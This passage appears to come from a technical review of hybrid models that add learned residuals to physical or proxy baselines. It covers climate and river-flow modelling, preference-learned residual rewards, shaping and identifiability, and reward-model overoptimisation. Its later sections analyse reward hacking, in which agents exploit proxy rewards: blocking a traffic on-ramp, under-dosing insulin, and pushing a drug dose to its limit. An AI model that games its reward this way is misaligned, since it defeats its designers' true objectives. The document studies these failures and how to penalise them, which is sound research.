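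1. An autoencoder converts the two values at each of 30 levels, temperature and moisture, into three new numbers, and reconstructs the original values from them. It trains on columns from both the present and the +4 K climate.
2. A predictor takes two of the three numbers at each level and estimates the effects of clouds and small-scale motions. It trains only on answers from the present climate.

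The third number gives the autoencoder somewhere to store information that does differ between the climates. A single loss trains both networks:

loss = a · reconstruction error + b · prediction error + c · distance between climates

The last term compares the values of each of the two shared numbers in the present and +4 K climates. It sorts both sets of values and uses the gaps between them to calculate the earth mover's distance. If the present values were 1, 2 and 3 and the warm values 2, 3 and 5, the gaps would be 1, 1 and 2. A small distance means that the predictor's inputs cover a similar range in both climates. If the weight c is too large, the autoencoder could reduce the distance to zero by returning the same value for every column, which would make the inputs useless.

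Liu and O'Gorman tested the method on simulations of an ocean-covered planet, with the output averaged to a 96 km grid. The table gives the share of variation explained, averaged over five predicted quantities and five random seeds.

| Inputs | Present climate | +4 K |
|---|---|---|
| Raw temperature and moisture | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned by CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

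Both kinds of adapted input cut the loss of accuracy by about half or more, without reducing accuracy in the present climate. At +4 K, the network with raw inputs greatly overestimated extreme tropical rain. The network with relative humidity and buoyancy underestimated tropical rain, and CERA came closest. CERA's advantage over the hand-made inputs was not robust, since the two did about equally well at +4 K in a second comparison that also included heating by radiation.

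CERA also had an advantage over the other networks because it trained on columns from the warmer climate, although without the correct outputs. Matching the range of the inputs doesn't guarantee that the same inputs lead to the same rainfall in both climates. The results suggest that this relationship stayed roughly the same higher in the atmosphere but changed more near the surface in the tropics, where CERA lost more skill. All of these tests were offline, so they don't show whether a climate model using CERA would stay accurate once errors fed back into the simulation.

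### River flow in warmer decades

Hydrologists can test extrapolation against real measurements. In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) used data from 918 catchments, the areas of land that drain to a river gauge, in and around the Alps. They trained the models on 1960–1990 and tested them on 2000–2023, when the typical catchment was 1.4 °C warmer. They also examined each catchment's five warmest years, which were 2.0 °C warmer.

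They compared three types of model:

- **Conceptual model:** HBV, a widely used Swedish model, represents a catchment as a set of stores for snow, soil moisture and groundwater. Simple formulas move water between them, and no water appears or disappears without a cause.
- **Pure network:** a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, keeps a running memory of past weather and predicts the flow directly. It has no built-in hydrology.
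- **Hybrid:** an LSTM sets the parameters of 16 copies of HBV, whose average gives the flow. Two of the parameters change daily, and the rest stay fixed within each test period.

In this parameter-learning hybrid, the network adds nothing to the predicted flow, so all of that flow must come from the recorded rain and snow or from water already in the model's stores.

The standard accuracy score in hydrology is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

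NSE = 1 − Σ(Q − Q̂)² / Σ(Q − Q̄)²

Here Q is the measured flow on a given day, Q̂ the predicted flow and Q̄ the average measured flow. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0. An NSE of 0.75 means the model's squared error is a quarter of the error from always predicting the average.

Bohl and colleagues tested the network and the hybrid on catchments left out of training, so both had to cope with a new place as well as a new period. For the conceptual model, they borrowed parameters from the ten most similar catchments. They also ran a version calibrated on each catchment's own record. These are the median scores:

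| Model | 1960–1990 | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure network | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Hybrid | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Conceptual, borrowed parameters | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Conceptual, calibrated locally | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Within a single catchment, the pure network's NSE typically fell by 0.03 from the first period to the second and by 0.04 in the warmest years. For the hybrid and the conceptual model with borrowed parameters, NSE typically did not change between the two periods, and in the warmest years it typically fell by 0.02 for the hybrid and 0.01 for the conceptual model.

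### Two meanings of good generalisation

Bohl and colleagues define good generalisation as a small loss of accuracy between the two periods. By that definition, the hybrid and the conceptual model with borrowed parameters generalised better than the network. If generalisation is instead judged by accuracy in the new conditions, the network did best, because its NSE was still the highest in the warmest years. Accuracy in the new conditions matters more to someone who needs river flows for 2000–2023, while the loss of accuracy matters more to someone planning for a climate well beyond 2 °C of warming, where a model that is already losing accuracy may lose much more.

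The ranking by accuracy also depends on the score. The Kling–Gupta efficiency combines three comparisons with the measurements:

KGE = 1 − √((1 − r)² + (1 − α)² + (1 − β)²)

In this score, r is the correlation between predicted and measured flow, α the ratio of their variability and β the ratio of their averages. The network's score fell from 0.76 to 0.71 and then to 0.69 in the warmest years. The hybrid's started at 0.72 and ended at 0.69. The network still predicted the timing of flow well, with r above 0.9 throughout, but it underestimated the average flow by about 6% in 2000–2023.

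The conceptual model with borrowed parameters had only a small drop in KGE, but it was the least accurate model in every period, so a small drop doesn't always indicate a good model. With locally calibrated parameters, the same equations typically lost 0.05 in KGE, as much as the pure network. Part of this drop is probably the ordinary gap between calibration data and new data, because this was the only version tested on the records used to fit it. Still, the result shows that physical equations alone don't guarantee a small drop.

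The hybrid also had an advantage over the conceptual models, which kept their old parameters. Bohl and colleagues let the hybrid's network re-estimate the fixed parameters in its equations from the new climate's weather (2000–2023), though not from its river flows.

Planners often care most about how much the flow will change. Measured average flow was 4.6% lower in 2000–2023 than in 1960–1990. The pure network predicted a fall of 8.5%, the hybrid 7.6% and the conceptual model 5.0%. The conceptual model was therefore the closest, although it was the least accurate from day to day, and the hybrid was almost as far off as the network. In the five warmest years, measured flow was 9.4% lower, and the hybrid came closest with 10.1%, compared with 12.6% for the network and 7.4% for the conceptual model. For high flows, the hybrid and the conceptual model both matched the measured changes well,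 while the network overestimated the decline.

### Snow

The hybrid's smaller loss disappeared in catchments where more than 30% of precipitation falls as snow.

| NSE | Snow, 1960–1990 | Snow, warmest years | Rain, 1960–1990 | Rain, warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure network | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Hybrid | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Conceptual, borrowed parameters | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

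All three models lost accuracy in the snowy catchments, by amounts that did not differ significantly, and the network remained the most accurate. Warming changes these catchments more than the others because precipitation that used to stay on the ground as snow until spring now falls as rain or melts early.

The hybrid's equations seem to be part of the problem. HBV calculates snowmelt in proportion to how far the air temperature exceeds a threshold, ignoring sunshine, wind and humidity. Bohl and colleagues compared the simulated snow with snow maps for Switzerland and Austria. The hybrid underestimated the water in the snowpack by 24% in 1960–1990 and by 33% in the warmest years, while the conceptual model's underestimate grew from 22% to 37%. The maps come partly from models, but the hybrid and the conceptual model also both underestimated river flow in the melt season.

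Faulty measurements may also contribute. Wind blows snow past rain gauges, so the recorded precipitation is often too low. A pure network can learn to predict more water than the gauges recorded, but the hybrid can't, because its equations conserve water. Real catchments do conserve water, but when the recorded precipitation is too low, enforcing conservation makes the predicted flow too low as well. In 2000–2023, the hybrid underestimated the average flow in snowy catchments by 14%, against 7% for the network.

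### Floods beyond the record

Warming can also bring heavier rain than any in the training data. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the same three types of model predict unusually large floods in 531 American river basins. The researchers trained the models only on years in which the flow never exceeded the five-year flood, a level that a river exceeds about once in five years, and tested them on years in which it did.

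Over the whole test period, the network had an NSE of 0.75, the hybrid 0.71 and the conceptual model 0.64. For floods above the 25-year level, the difference between the network and the hybrid was smaller than the variation between random seeds. None of the models extrapolated well to floods above the 50-year level, where all three were typically wrong by about 60%.

They failed for different reasons. The LSTM's memory units have bounded outputs, so, like the sigmoid networks described earlier, it levels off. Its final layer adds up these outputs hᵢ, each between −1 and 1, with fixed weights wᵢ and a constant b:

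Q = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ, so Q can never exceed b + Σ |wᵢ|

This network could not predict a flow above 83.9 mm per day, and the highest it did predict was 78.9. (Hydrologists divide the flow by the catchment's area, which gives a depth of water.) In a cluster of wet basins in the Pacific Northwest, the hybrid did better than the network on floods above the 100-year level. Seven of the ten basins with the highest errors there had floods above the network's limit, so the network could not have predicted those floods correctly, however much rain fell.

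The hybrid has no such limit, but Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found that its equations limited it in other ways. In HBV, all the water passes through stores that release it gradually, which flattens the peak of a sudden flood. This probably explains why the pure network did better in the dry central United States, where rain from short, intense storms runs straight off the surface. The hybrid's network can partly compensate by changing a parameter that controls how quickly rain moves to the other stores, but in intense events this parameter reached the limit of its permitted range. In two of the largest floods, more water left the basin than the gauges had recorded as rain. The hybrid could not reproduce those floods, for the same reason that it underestimated flow in snowy catchments.

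Leaving known floods out of the training data makes the network's limit lower than it would be in practice, so Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) kept them in for *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*. They trained a network on 196 Swiss catchments, where the largest recorded flow was 183 mm per day, but its limit was still only 73 mm per day. Only 66 days in the training data, about 0.01% of the total, exceeded that limit. Fitting so few days at the expense of ordinary ones would do little to reduce the squared error used in training. This may explain the low limit, though Baste and colleagues could not establish that it was the cause.

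They then replaced the rain on 201 wet days with the amounts that engineers use to design flood defences, up to the heaviest rain expected once in 300 years. In the three most responsive events, the 300-year rain brought 39% more water than the 50-year rain. The network's predicted peak flow rose by 6% and the hybrid's by 51%. Even with an unrealistic 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days, the network never predicted more than 60 mm per day. A larger network that was also trained on American data reached 110 mm per day, but those data included a flow of 299 mm per day.

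Nobody knows the true flows for these invented storms. Hydrologists generally expect a larger share of rain to run off in heavier storms because the ground becomes saturated, so the network's flattening response is very probably wrong. The hybrid's response is nearly proportional because HBV's stores release water in proportion to what they hold. This is more plausible but may still be too weak.

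The network inside the hybrid also levels off in extreme rain. Baste and colleagues found that this did little harm, because the levelled-off network returns nearly constant parameters and the rain still enters the equations directly. The position of the learned part decides the result in this case, since the same kind of network puts a ceiling on the flow when it predicts the flow itself but not when it sets the parameters.

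An additive hybrid, in which a bounded network corrects HBV's output, would also avoid the ceiling, because HBV's own prediction would keep rising with the rain as the correction leveled off. Some hybrids instead feed the conceptual model's output into an LSTM and use the LSTM's output as the final prediction, which would reintroduce the ceiling. None of these river studies tested either design, so they don't show whether a parameter-learning hybrid predicts better under warming than an additive one.

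## Residual reward models and what preferences can identify

A residual reward model learns its correction from people's choices between pairs of attempts. People can usually watch a robot make two attempts and pick the better one, but no instrument can measure how much reward a movement deserves in the way a gauge measures how much water leaves a catchment.

### From choices to a correction

In the model that Cao and colleagues built, the residual also receives the baseline's value as an input, so the reward for taking action a in state s is

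r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

The baseline r⁰ stays fixed. For a robot arm that has to move an object, it can be as simple as the negative sum of the distances from hand to object and from object to goal. The residual network ends in a tanh function, so its output lies between −1 and 1.

The training data are choices between two segments of behaviour, A and B, each 50 steps long. Let R(A) be the sum of r over segment A. The Bradley–Terry model turns the two sums into a probability:

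P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

A gap of 1 in A's favour gives a 73% chance that the judge picks A, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts r′ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

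Suppose the total baseline reward is −20 for A and −18 for B, so the model gives A only a 12% probability of being chosen, but the judge picks A. If the residual adds 0.04 to each of A's steps and subtracts 0.04 from each of B's, the totals become −18 and −20, and the probability rises to 88%. Adding 0.08 to each of A's steps and leaving B alone also gives 88%, and so does adding 0.8 to just five of A's steps. Only further comparisons can show which of these corrections is right.

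Cao and colleagues justify the design with a Gaussian prior centred on the baseline, which leads to a penalty on the square of r′, much like APHYNITY's, but in practice they replaced the penalty with the tanh limit. Unlike a penalty, which favours the smallest correction that explains the choices, the limit does not distinguish between corrections that stay within it.

The residual can only correct a baseline of comparable size. According to the paper's main text, Cao and colleagues standardised the baseline by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. An appendix describes a different rule, which does not subtract the mean and divides by the standard deviation only if it exceeds 1. Most of the baselines had a standard deviation of 1 or less, so this rule left them unchanged.

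### How much the residual corrected

The main tests used simulated tasks, such as pressing a button or unlocking a door, and a program with access to the true reward supplied the preferences. In tests comparing the baseline alone with the full model, which adds the residual, agents trained on the baseline succeeded at most 60% of the time. Agents trained on the full model reached 100%, even when the baseline covered only part of the task.

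Cao and colleagues also negated the baseline, so that it rewarded the robot for keeping away from the object and the goal. The full model still reached 100%. The negated baseline dominated the total reward for about the first 30,000 steps, but within 50,000 steps the model ranked nearly all pairs correctly, and the residual soon outweighed the baseline. Giving the network r⁰ as an input probably helped, because the residual could then learn r′ = −2r⁰, which would turn the negated baseline back into the original. On the door-unlocking task, however, the model with this baseline learned more slowly than PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the whole reward from preferences.

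A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that the baseline was any good, just as a physical hybrid's accurate predictions are weak evidence that its coefficients are correct.

Wrong labels were harder to overcome. When the program gave the wrong answer in 15% of comparisons on the button task, success fell to between 29% and 49%, depending on the baseline. A method with no baseline reached 2%, so the baseline still helped a lot. But even 49% is below the 60% that the best uncorrected baseline reached, which suggests that a correction learned from bad labels can be worse than none. The comparison is loose, because the 60% may come from the other task and the training methods differed.

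The Bradley–Terry model assigns almost no probability to a mistake on a comparison with a large reward gap, so a few such mistakes can badly distort the residual. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* adjusts the model to allow for a constant error rate, however large the gap. Cao and colleagues' loss has no such adjustment.

None of these results tests extrapolation. On the robot-arm tasks, the program labelled another 50 pairs from the robot's own recorded behaviour every 5,000 steps, and the residual trained on them. When the robot started doing something new, the residual could soon train on labels for it. The trained policies also worked on a real arm, but by then they no longer used the reward model.

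A proxy can also stay uncorrected when the method relies on the agent's own behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adapted the method to four tasks in which the proxy leads to reward hacking, including the blocked on-ramp. They concluded that, even after many comparisons, the proxy alone did not guide the agent well enough to find the behaviour it needed to learn from. They used a different learning algorithm and compared whole episodes, so this was not an exact replication.

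### What the comparisons leave open

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the total for each 50-step segment by 50c. The difference between any two segments stays the same, and so does every preference probability. Comparisons of equal-length segments therefore can't determine the constant.

This does no harm if every episode has the same length, as in the tasks that Cao and colleagues used, but it can do great harm if the agent's actions affect when the episode ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step turns that loss into a gain of 1, so the robot does best by never reaching the goal. Standardising a baseline could cause the same problem. For example, a baseline equal to minus the distance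 to the goal is never positive, but subtracting its mean makes it positive near the goal, so a robot could collect reward by staying there without finishing.

Comparisons between 50-step segments determine the reward up to an added constant if the robot can get from any step to any other in some multiple of 50 steps. To see why, suppose that r and r + d give the same probabilities for every pair of segments. Then d must have the same sum over every segment. Sliding a segment forward by one step drops its first step and adds the step 50 places later, so d must be equal at those two steps. Since jumps of 50 steps connect any step to any other, d is the same everywhere.

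That argument needs unlimited comparisons and judges who make random errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, because the frequency of errors shows how far apart two options are in reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that error-free choices reveal only an order. Knox and colleagues show why this can matter. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one is equally likely to lose 10 or win a prize. A judge who never errs ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risky action is worth −0.5 on average with a prize of 9 and +0.5 with a prize of 11, so the best action depends on the prize. Comparing longer segments with several outcomes would help, since a win and a loss together beat two safe results only if the prize exceeds 10.

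The comparisons also leave the reward undetermined in any state that no judged segment contains. There, the learned reward depends on how the network extrapolates, as the physical residuals did. Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot determine the reward for steps that are impossible in the training environment. They note that if the agent later works somewhere with very different reachable states, the learned reward will depend mostly on the learner's inductive biases.

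### Potential-based shaping

Two rewards can also differ at nearly every step and still favour the same behaviour. Give each state s a score Φ(s), called a potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. If γ = 1 and Φ is minus the distance to the goal in metres, moving from 5 metres away to 3 metres away adds 2 to the reward and moving back subtracts 2, so the robot gains nothing by going back and forth. If Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, the added terms cancel over a whole episode except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence.

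Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this change, called potential-based shaping, never alters which behaviour is best. It is the only change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, that guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of hand-designed rewards to extra terms that did not have this form. The distance baseline that Cao and colleagues used also lacks this form, since it rewards being close rather than getting closer.

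Adding a constant to the reward is equivalent to potential-based shaping with the same potential in every state. This becomes dangerous when episodes can end early, because a nonzero constant potential violates the requirement that the potential be zero in the final state, so the shaping may change which policy is optimal.

How much shaping the comparisons can detect depends on what the judges see. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of whole trajectories from the start can't detect shaping if every starting state has the same potential. Comparisons of shorter segments can, because shaping adds roughly Φ(end) − Φ(start) to a segment's total, and this differs between segments. If the judges may also compare segments of different lengths, the comparisons also determine the constant offset. In principle, that includes comparing a single step with an empty segment, which would be a strange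 comparison to ask a person to make.

### Frozen and adjustable proxies

If the proxy reward is frozen, like a fixed simulator, there is no ambiguity about how the total reward splits into proxy and residual. The residual is then ambiguous only in the ways the total reward is, such as by an additive constant.

The split between the proxy and the residual becomes ambiguous again if training also adjusts the proxy's weights. For example, if the proxy is −w · distance, the residual can offset any change in w that doesn't push the residual past its limits.

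Ni, Lu and Cai (2026), in *CoRe*, revise the proxy during training. A language model writes four candidate formulas in each of five rounds, and the program keeps the one that agrees with the most preference labels. A residual network trains on the same labels, which come from a model that watches pairs of videos. The reward is the sum of the two parts. These are success rates in per cent on three of the ten tasks:

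| Reward | Button press | Hammer | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formula alone | 17 | 34 | 50 |
| Formula alone after four revisions | 59 | 54 | 88 |
| Residual alone | 9 | 49 | 36 |
| Formula and residual | 100 | 98 | 100 |

The combination works better than either part. The selection rule also limits the ambiguity because it is applied to each formula without the residual, much as some engineers fit the physics baseline first. But it doesn't determine the formula's scale. Doubling a formula leaves its rankings unchanged, so the original and doubled formulas agree with the same labels but need different residuals. The 98 to 100% success rates therefore don't show that the formula captured everything it should have, leaving only the rest to the network.

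### Reading a residual as a list of omissions

It is tempting to inspect a trained residual to find out what the proxy missed. Even with a frozen proxy, this can mislead.

Suppose the robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal has a proxy reward that keeps this penalty but also adds 1 for each step towards the goal and subtracts 1 for each step away. The added term is potential-based shaping, so the proxy already produces the right behaviour and needs no correction, but the residual still depends on how people judge.

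The Bradley–Terry formula above assumes that they compare sums of rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that they compare regret, meaning how far each segment falls short of the best possible decisions. In their experiment, regret predicted people's choices better. For the robot, a step towards the goal has a regret of 0 and a step away has a regret of 2. Ignoring the constant offset, the two kinds of judge would lead to these rewards per step:

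| | Step towards goal | Step away from goal |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | −1 |
| Proxy | 0 | −2 |
| Residual, if people compare sums | −1 | +1 |
| Residual, if people compare regret | 0 | 0 |

The third row only removes harmless guidance from the proxy, though a reader might take it to mean that people want the robot to move away from the goal. The fourth row is zero because regret in a deterministic task equals the loss from shaping the true reward with each state's value, and the proxy already contains that shaping.

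Real judges may not follow either rule exactly. In a trial, Cao and colleagues showed five volunteers each segment's total reward as a reference. In some comparisons, most volunteers still preferred the segment with the lower total because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. A residual trained on such choices would partly describe people's taste in movement, which the simulator's "true" reward also lacks.

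One remedy for shaping is to choose a standard version of the reward before inspecting it. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats rewards that differ only by shaping as equivalent and trains a network to find the potential that makes the reward easiest to read. Applied to the robot's residual, this could remove the third row. Someone still has to decide what counts as easy to read, and the method doesn't help with states that nobody has judged.

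Besides shaping, the choice of which trajectory to correct is also ambiguous. When a proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the residual can raise the preferred trajectory's reward or lower the other's. On the highway, it could reward letting cars merge or punish blocking the ramp. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues resolve this ambiguity with two penalties. One keeps the correction near zero on pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly, and the other keeps it near zero on the preferred trajectory of each misranked pair, so most corrections lower reward. The penalties weaken as training continues.

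This rule suits proxies that overrate bad behaviour, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the usual cause of reward hacking. In their insulin task, however, the proxy includes the cost of treatment and so underrates good care. An accurate correction would therefore need to add some reward. Their method still beat the alternatives on that task, so its success doesn't show that its deductions correctly described the proxy's faults.

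### What a bounded residual cannot cancel

Cao and colleagues did not test one consequence of the tanh limit, although their appendix warns that the residual could not correct a baseline with a much larger spread. The consequence described below is an inference from the design.

Suppose the baseline is standardised as the main text describes and then negated, so high values mark bad behaviour. In a state three standard deviations above the mean, r⁰ is 3 and the residual can subtract at most 1, so the total is at least 2. In an average state, r⁰ is 0 and the residual can add at most 1, so the total is at most 1. The model must therefore rank the bad state above the average one, no matter how many people prefer the average one. In general, the residual can reverse the baseline's ranking of two states only if their baseline values differ by less than 2.

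The successful test with a negated baseline doesn't contradict this. The hand-written baselines had values of about 1 or less, and under the appendix's rule they entered the sum unscaled, so the residual could outweigh them. *CoRe* limits the residual more tightly, because Ni and colleagues clip both the formula and the residual to between −0.5 and 0.5. If the formula gives one state 0.5 and another −0.5, the residual can at best make their total rewards equal.

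If a standardised baseline followed a bell curve, only about one step in 740 would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, so such states would have little effect on average scores in training. But a reward-seeking agent has a reason to look for them, and a baseline such as distance can keep growing far beyond its training values. The coarse-grained protein models also combined a bounded tanh network with a baseline that rises without limit. That was a safeguard there, because atoms repel each other at close range, but with a negated distance reward the same design would keep sending the robot away from its goal.

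## Extrapolation when a policy is optimised against a corrected reward

A climate hybrid's corrections change the state it receives at the next step. Similarly, a reward model's scores change an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and the policy determines which situations the model scores next. In both cases, a residual fitted to limited data can soon receive inputs unlike those data, and good offline test results give little warning of this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model's accuracy on the labelled outputs doesn't guarantee accuracy on the outputs that the policy moves towards.

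Optimisation steers an agent towards whatever the reward model overrates, whereas a simulation reaches states where its model is wrong without being steered there. Suppose that 1,000 actions are equally good, and that the reward model's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The average error for a randomly chosen action is zero, but the model overrates the top-scoring action by about 3.2 on average.

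Engineers meet the same problem when they use a hybrid to choose operating conditions. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (2026) examines models of a chemical plant that makes vinyl acetate, including hybrids that combine known mass balances with a neural network for the reaction rates. It shows that a model can predict a plant's measurements well and still be a poor guide to the most profitable conditions. In one case, training started from network weights that already gave the right profit for each condition and moved away from them, probably because many sets of weights fit the measurements about equally well but imply different optima.

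### A reward that rises and then falls

Suppose an agent chooses a dose x between 0 and 30 of a drug that helps in small amounts and harms in large ones. The true reward is

R(x) = x − 0.05x²

and the proxy is r⁰ = x. The missing term is the same as the falling ball's missing drag, and the labels again cover only 0 to 5. The best dose is 10, with a reward of 5. The best labelled dose is 5, which earns 3.75, and a dose of 30 earns −15.

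Suppose also that the residual is exactly right from 0 to 5. Its slope at 5 is −0.5, so continuing it in a straight line gives 1.25 − 0.5x. Adding the proxy gives 1.25 + 0.5x, which keeps rising, so the agent chooses 30. The agent also chooses 30 with the other continuations described earlier. The last column shows how far the labels would have to extend before the agent stopped choosing 30.

| Residual beyond the labels | Predicted reward at x = 30 | Labels needed up to |
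|---|---|---|
| Continues in a straight line | 16.25 | 10 |
| Stays at its edge value | 28.75 | 22.4 |
| Moves to its training average | 29.6 | 30 |
| Returns to zero | 30 | 30 |

The straight line was by far the best continuation for the ball, but here it is no better than the others until the labels reach 10. The agent responds only to which dose scores highest, so even a tiny slope with the wrong sign sends it to the limit. Once the labels reach 10, the type of learner matters a lot. A straight-line residual needs labels only slightly past the peak, while one that fades to zero needs them across the whole range.

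### Why a proxy is a weaker fallback than a physical law

The last row of the table corresponds to the climate modellers' novelty detector, which fell back on the baseline in unfamiliar states. Their baseline was fairly safe, but here the baseline is the reason the agent aims for 30, so switching the residual off removes the only thing that might have stopped it. Comparing segments of equal length also leaves an additive constant in the reward undetermined, so "no correction" has no fixed meaning. Physical models don't have this problem, because a heating correction of zero has a definite meaning.

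Physical laws such as conservation of mass have passed tests in conditions far beyond any one training set, whereas designers choose a proxy reward by imagining ordinary behaviour and picking a score that captures the objective there, as *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues. The paper defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations a base policy visits. It defines reward hacking as a policy optimised for the proxy earning less true reward than that base policy. In the traffic example, the proxy is average speed, and high average speed goes with short journeys as long as cars behave roughly as human drivers do. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so ordinary traffic provides almost no evidence about whether high average speed still goes with short journeys when cars do stop there.

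Even a very high correlation between the proxy x and the true reward gives no protection. For doses spread evenly from 0 to 5, the correlation is 0.996.

Some physical baselines include simplifications that are closer to proxies than to laws and fail in some conditions, such as HBV's snowmelt rule and the oil-well model's linear valve. But those hybrids also contained conservation laws or established flow equations. A hand-written reward often consists only of rules of thumb, and the agent has an incentive to find the conditions in which they fail.

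### How far a learned reward can be pushed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of this failure. Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, so they could calculate the true reward of any answer. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from the gold model. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

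They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the original, which compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each answer. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. With d as its square root, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more labels improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

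Ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall in true reward. If the learned score equalled the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimising it would partly select for noise but would never lower the true reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise doesn't fit these assumptions or something else is involved. Poor extrapolation is an obvious candidate.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory gives a gain proportional to

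√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed. The useful distance therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million roughly doubles it. The experiments fitted this well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well and the tests used neither human preferences nor full policy training.

The theory assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, so comparisons provide no information about answers that nobody compared. A good baseline would break that assumption by providing information about those answers. Both studies tested fully learned rewards, so they don't show how much a baseline would help.

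### Penalties for leaving the data

Engineers have long restricted optimisers that use learned models. Kahrs and Marquardt kept their optimiser inside convex hulls. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (2022) also describes subtracting a penalty for distance from the training data, and *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) describes rejecting designs on which several trained models disagree. These methods penalise or forbid unfamiliar choices, so they don't rely on the baseline being right about those choices.

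In the dose example, a limit of x ≤ 5 secures a reward of 3.75, three quarters of the maximum. A penalty needs the right strength. With a straight-line residual, the predicted reward rises by 0.5 per unit of dose, so a penalty of more than 0.5 per unit beyond 5 holds the agent at 5, and a smaller one still lets it go to 30. A penalty of λ(x − 5)² stops the agent at

x = 5 + 0.25/λ

With λ = 0.05, this is exactly the best dose, but a designer could choose that λ only by luck. Any λ above 0.025 gives a better dose than 5, and below 0.01 the penalty has no effect.

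Laidlaw and colleagues derived a penalty with a guarantee. For a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is r,

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under that policy. The χ² divergence measures how much more often the new policy visits certain situations than the base policy does. If the base policy spreads doses evenly from 0 to 5 and the new one uses only 4.5 to 5, each of those doses becomes ten times as likely and χ² = 10 − 1 = 9. The formula then guarantees a true gain of at least 1.42, and the actual gain is 1.54. For a dose of 30, which the base policy never uses, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

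The formula implies a penalty strength of σ_proxy · √(1 − r²). If the learned residual is perfect on familiar doses, r rises to 1 and the recommended strength falls to zero. The theorem still requires the policy to avoid situations that the base policy never visits, but a program that only set the penalty to zero would not enforce this, and the agent would go straight to a dose of 30.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on a chatbot and on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and insulin.

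| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.2 |
| Base policy | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 16.8 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 16.9 |
| True reward | −0.9 | −2.7 | −43.4 | – |

The insulin task shows why it matters what the penalty compares. The proxy includes the cost of treatment, so the policy gave slightly less insulin at each step. Each action stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Small errors build up in the same way in an online simulation. For the chatbot, the two types of comparison are equivalent, so any difference in results could come only from replacing KL with χ², and that difference was small.

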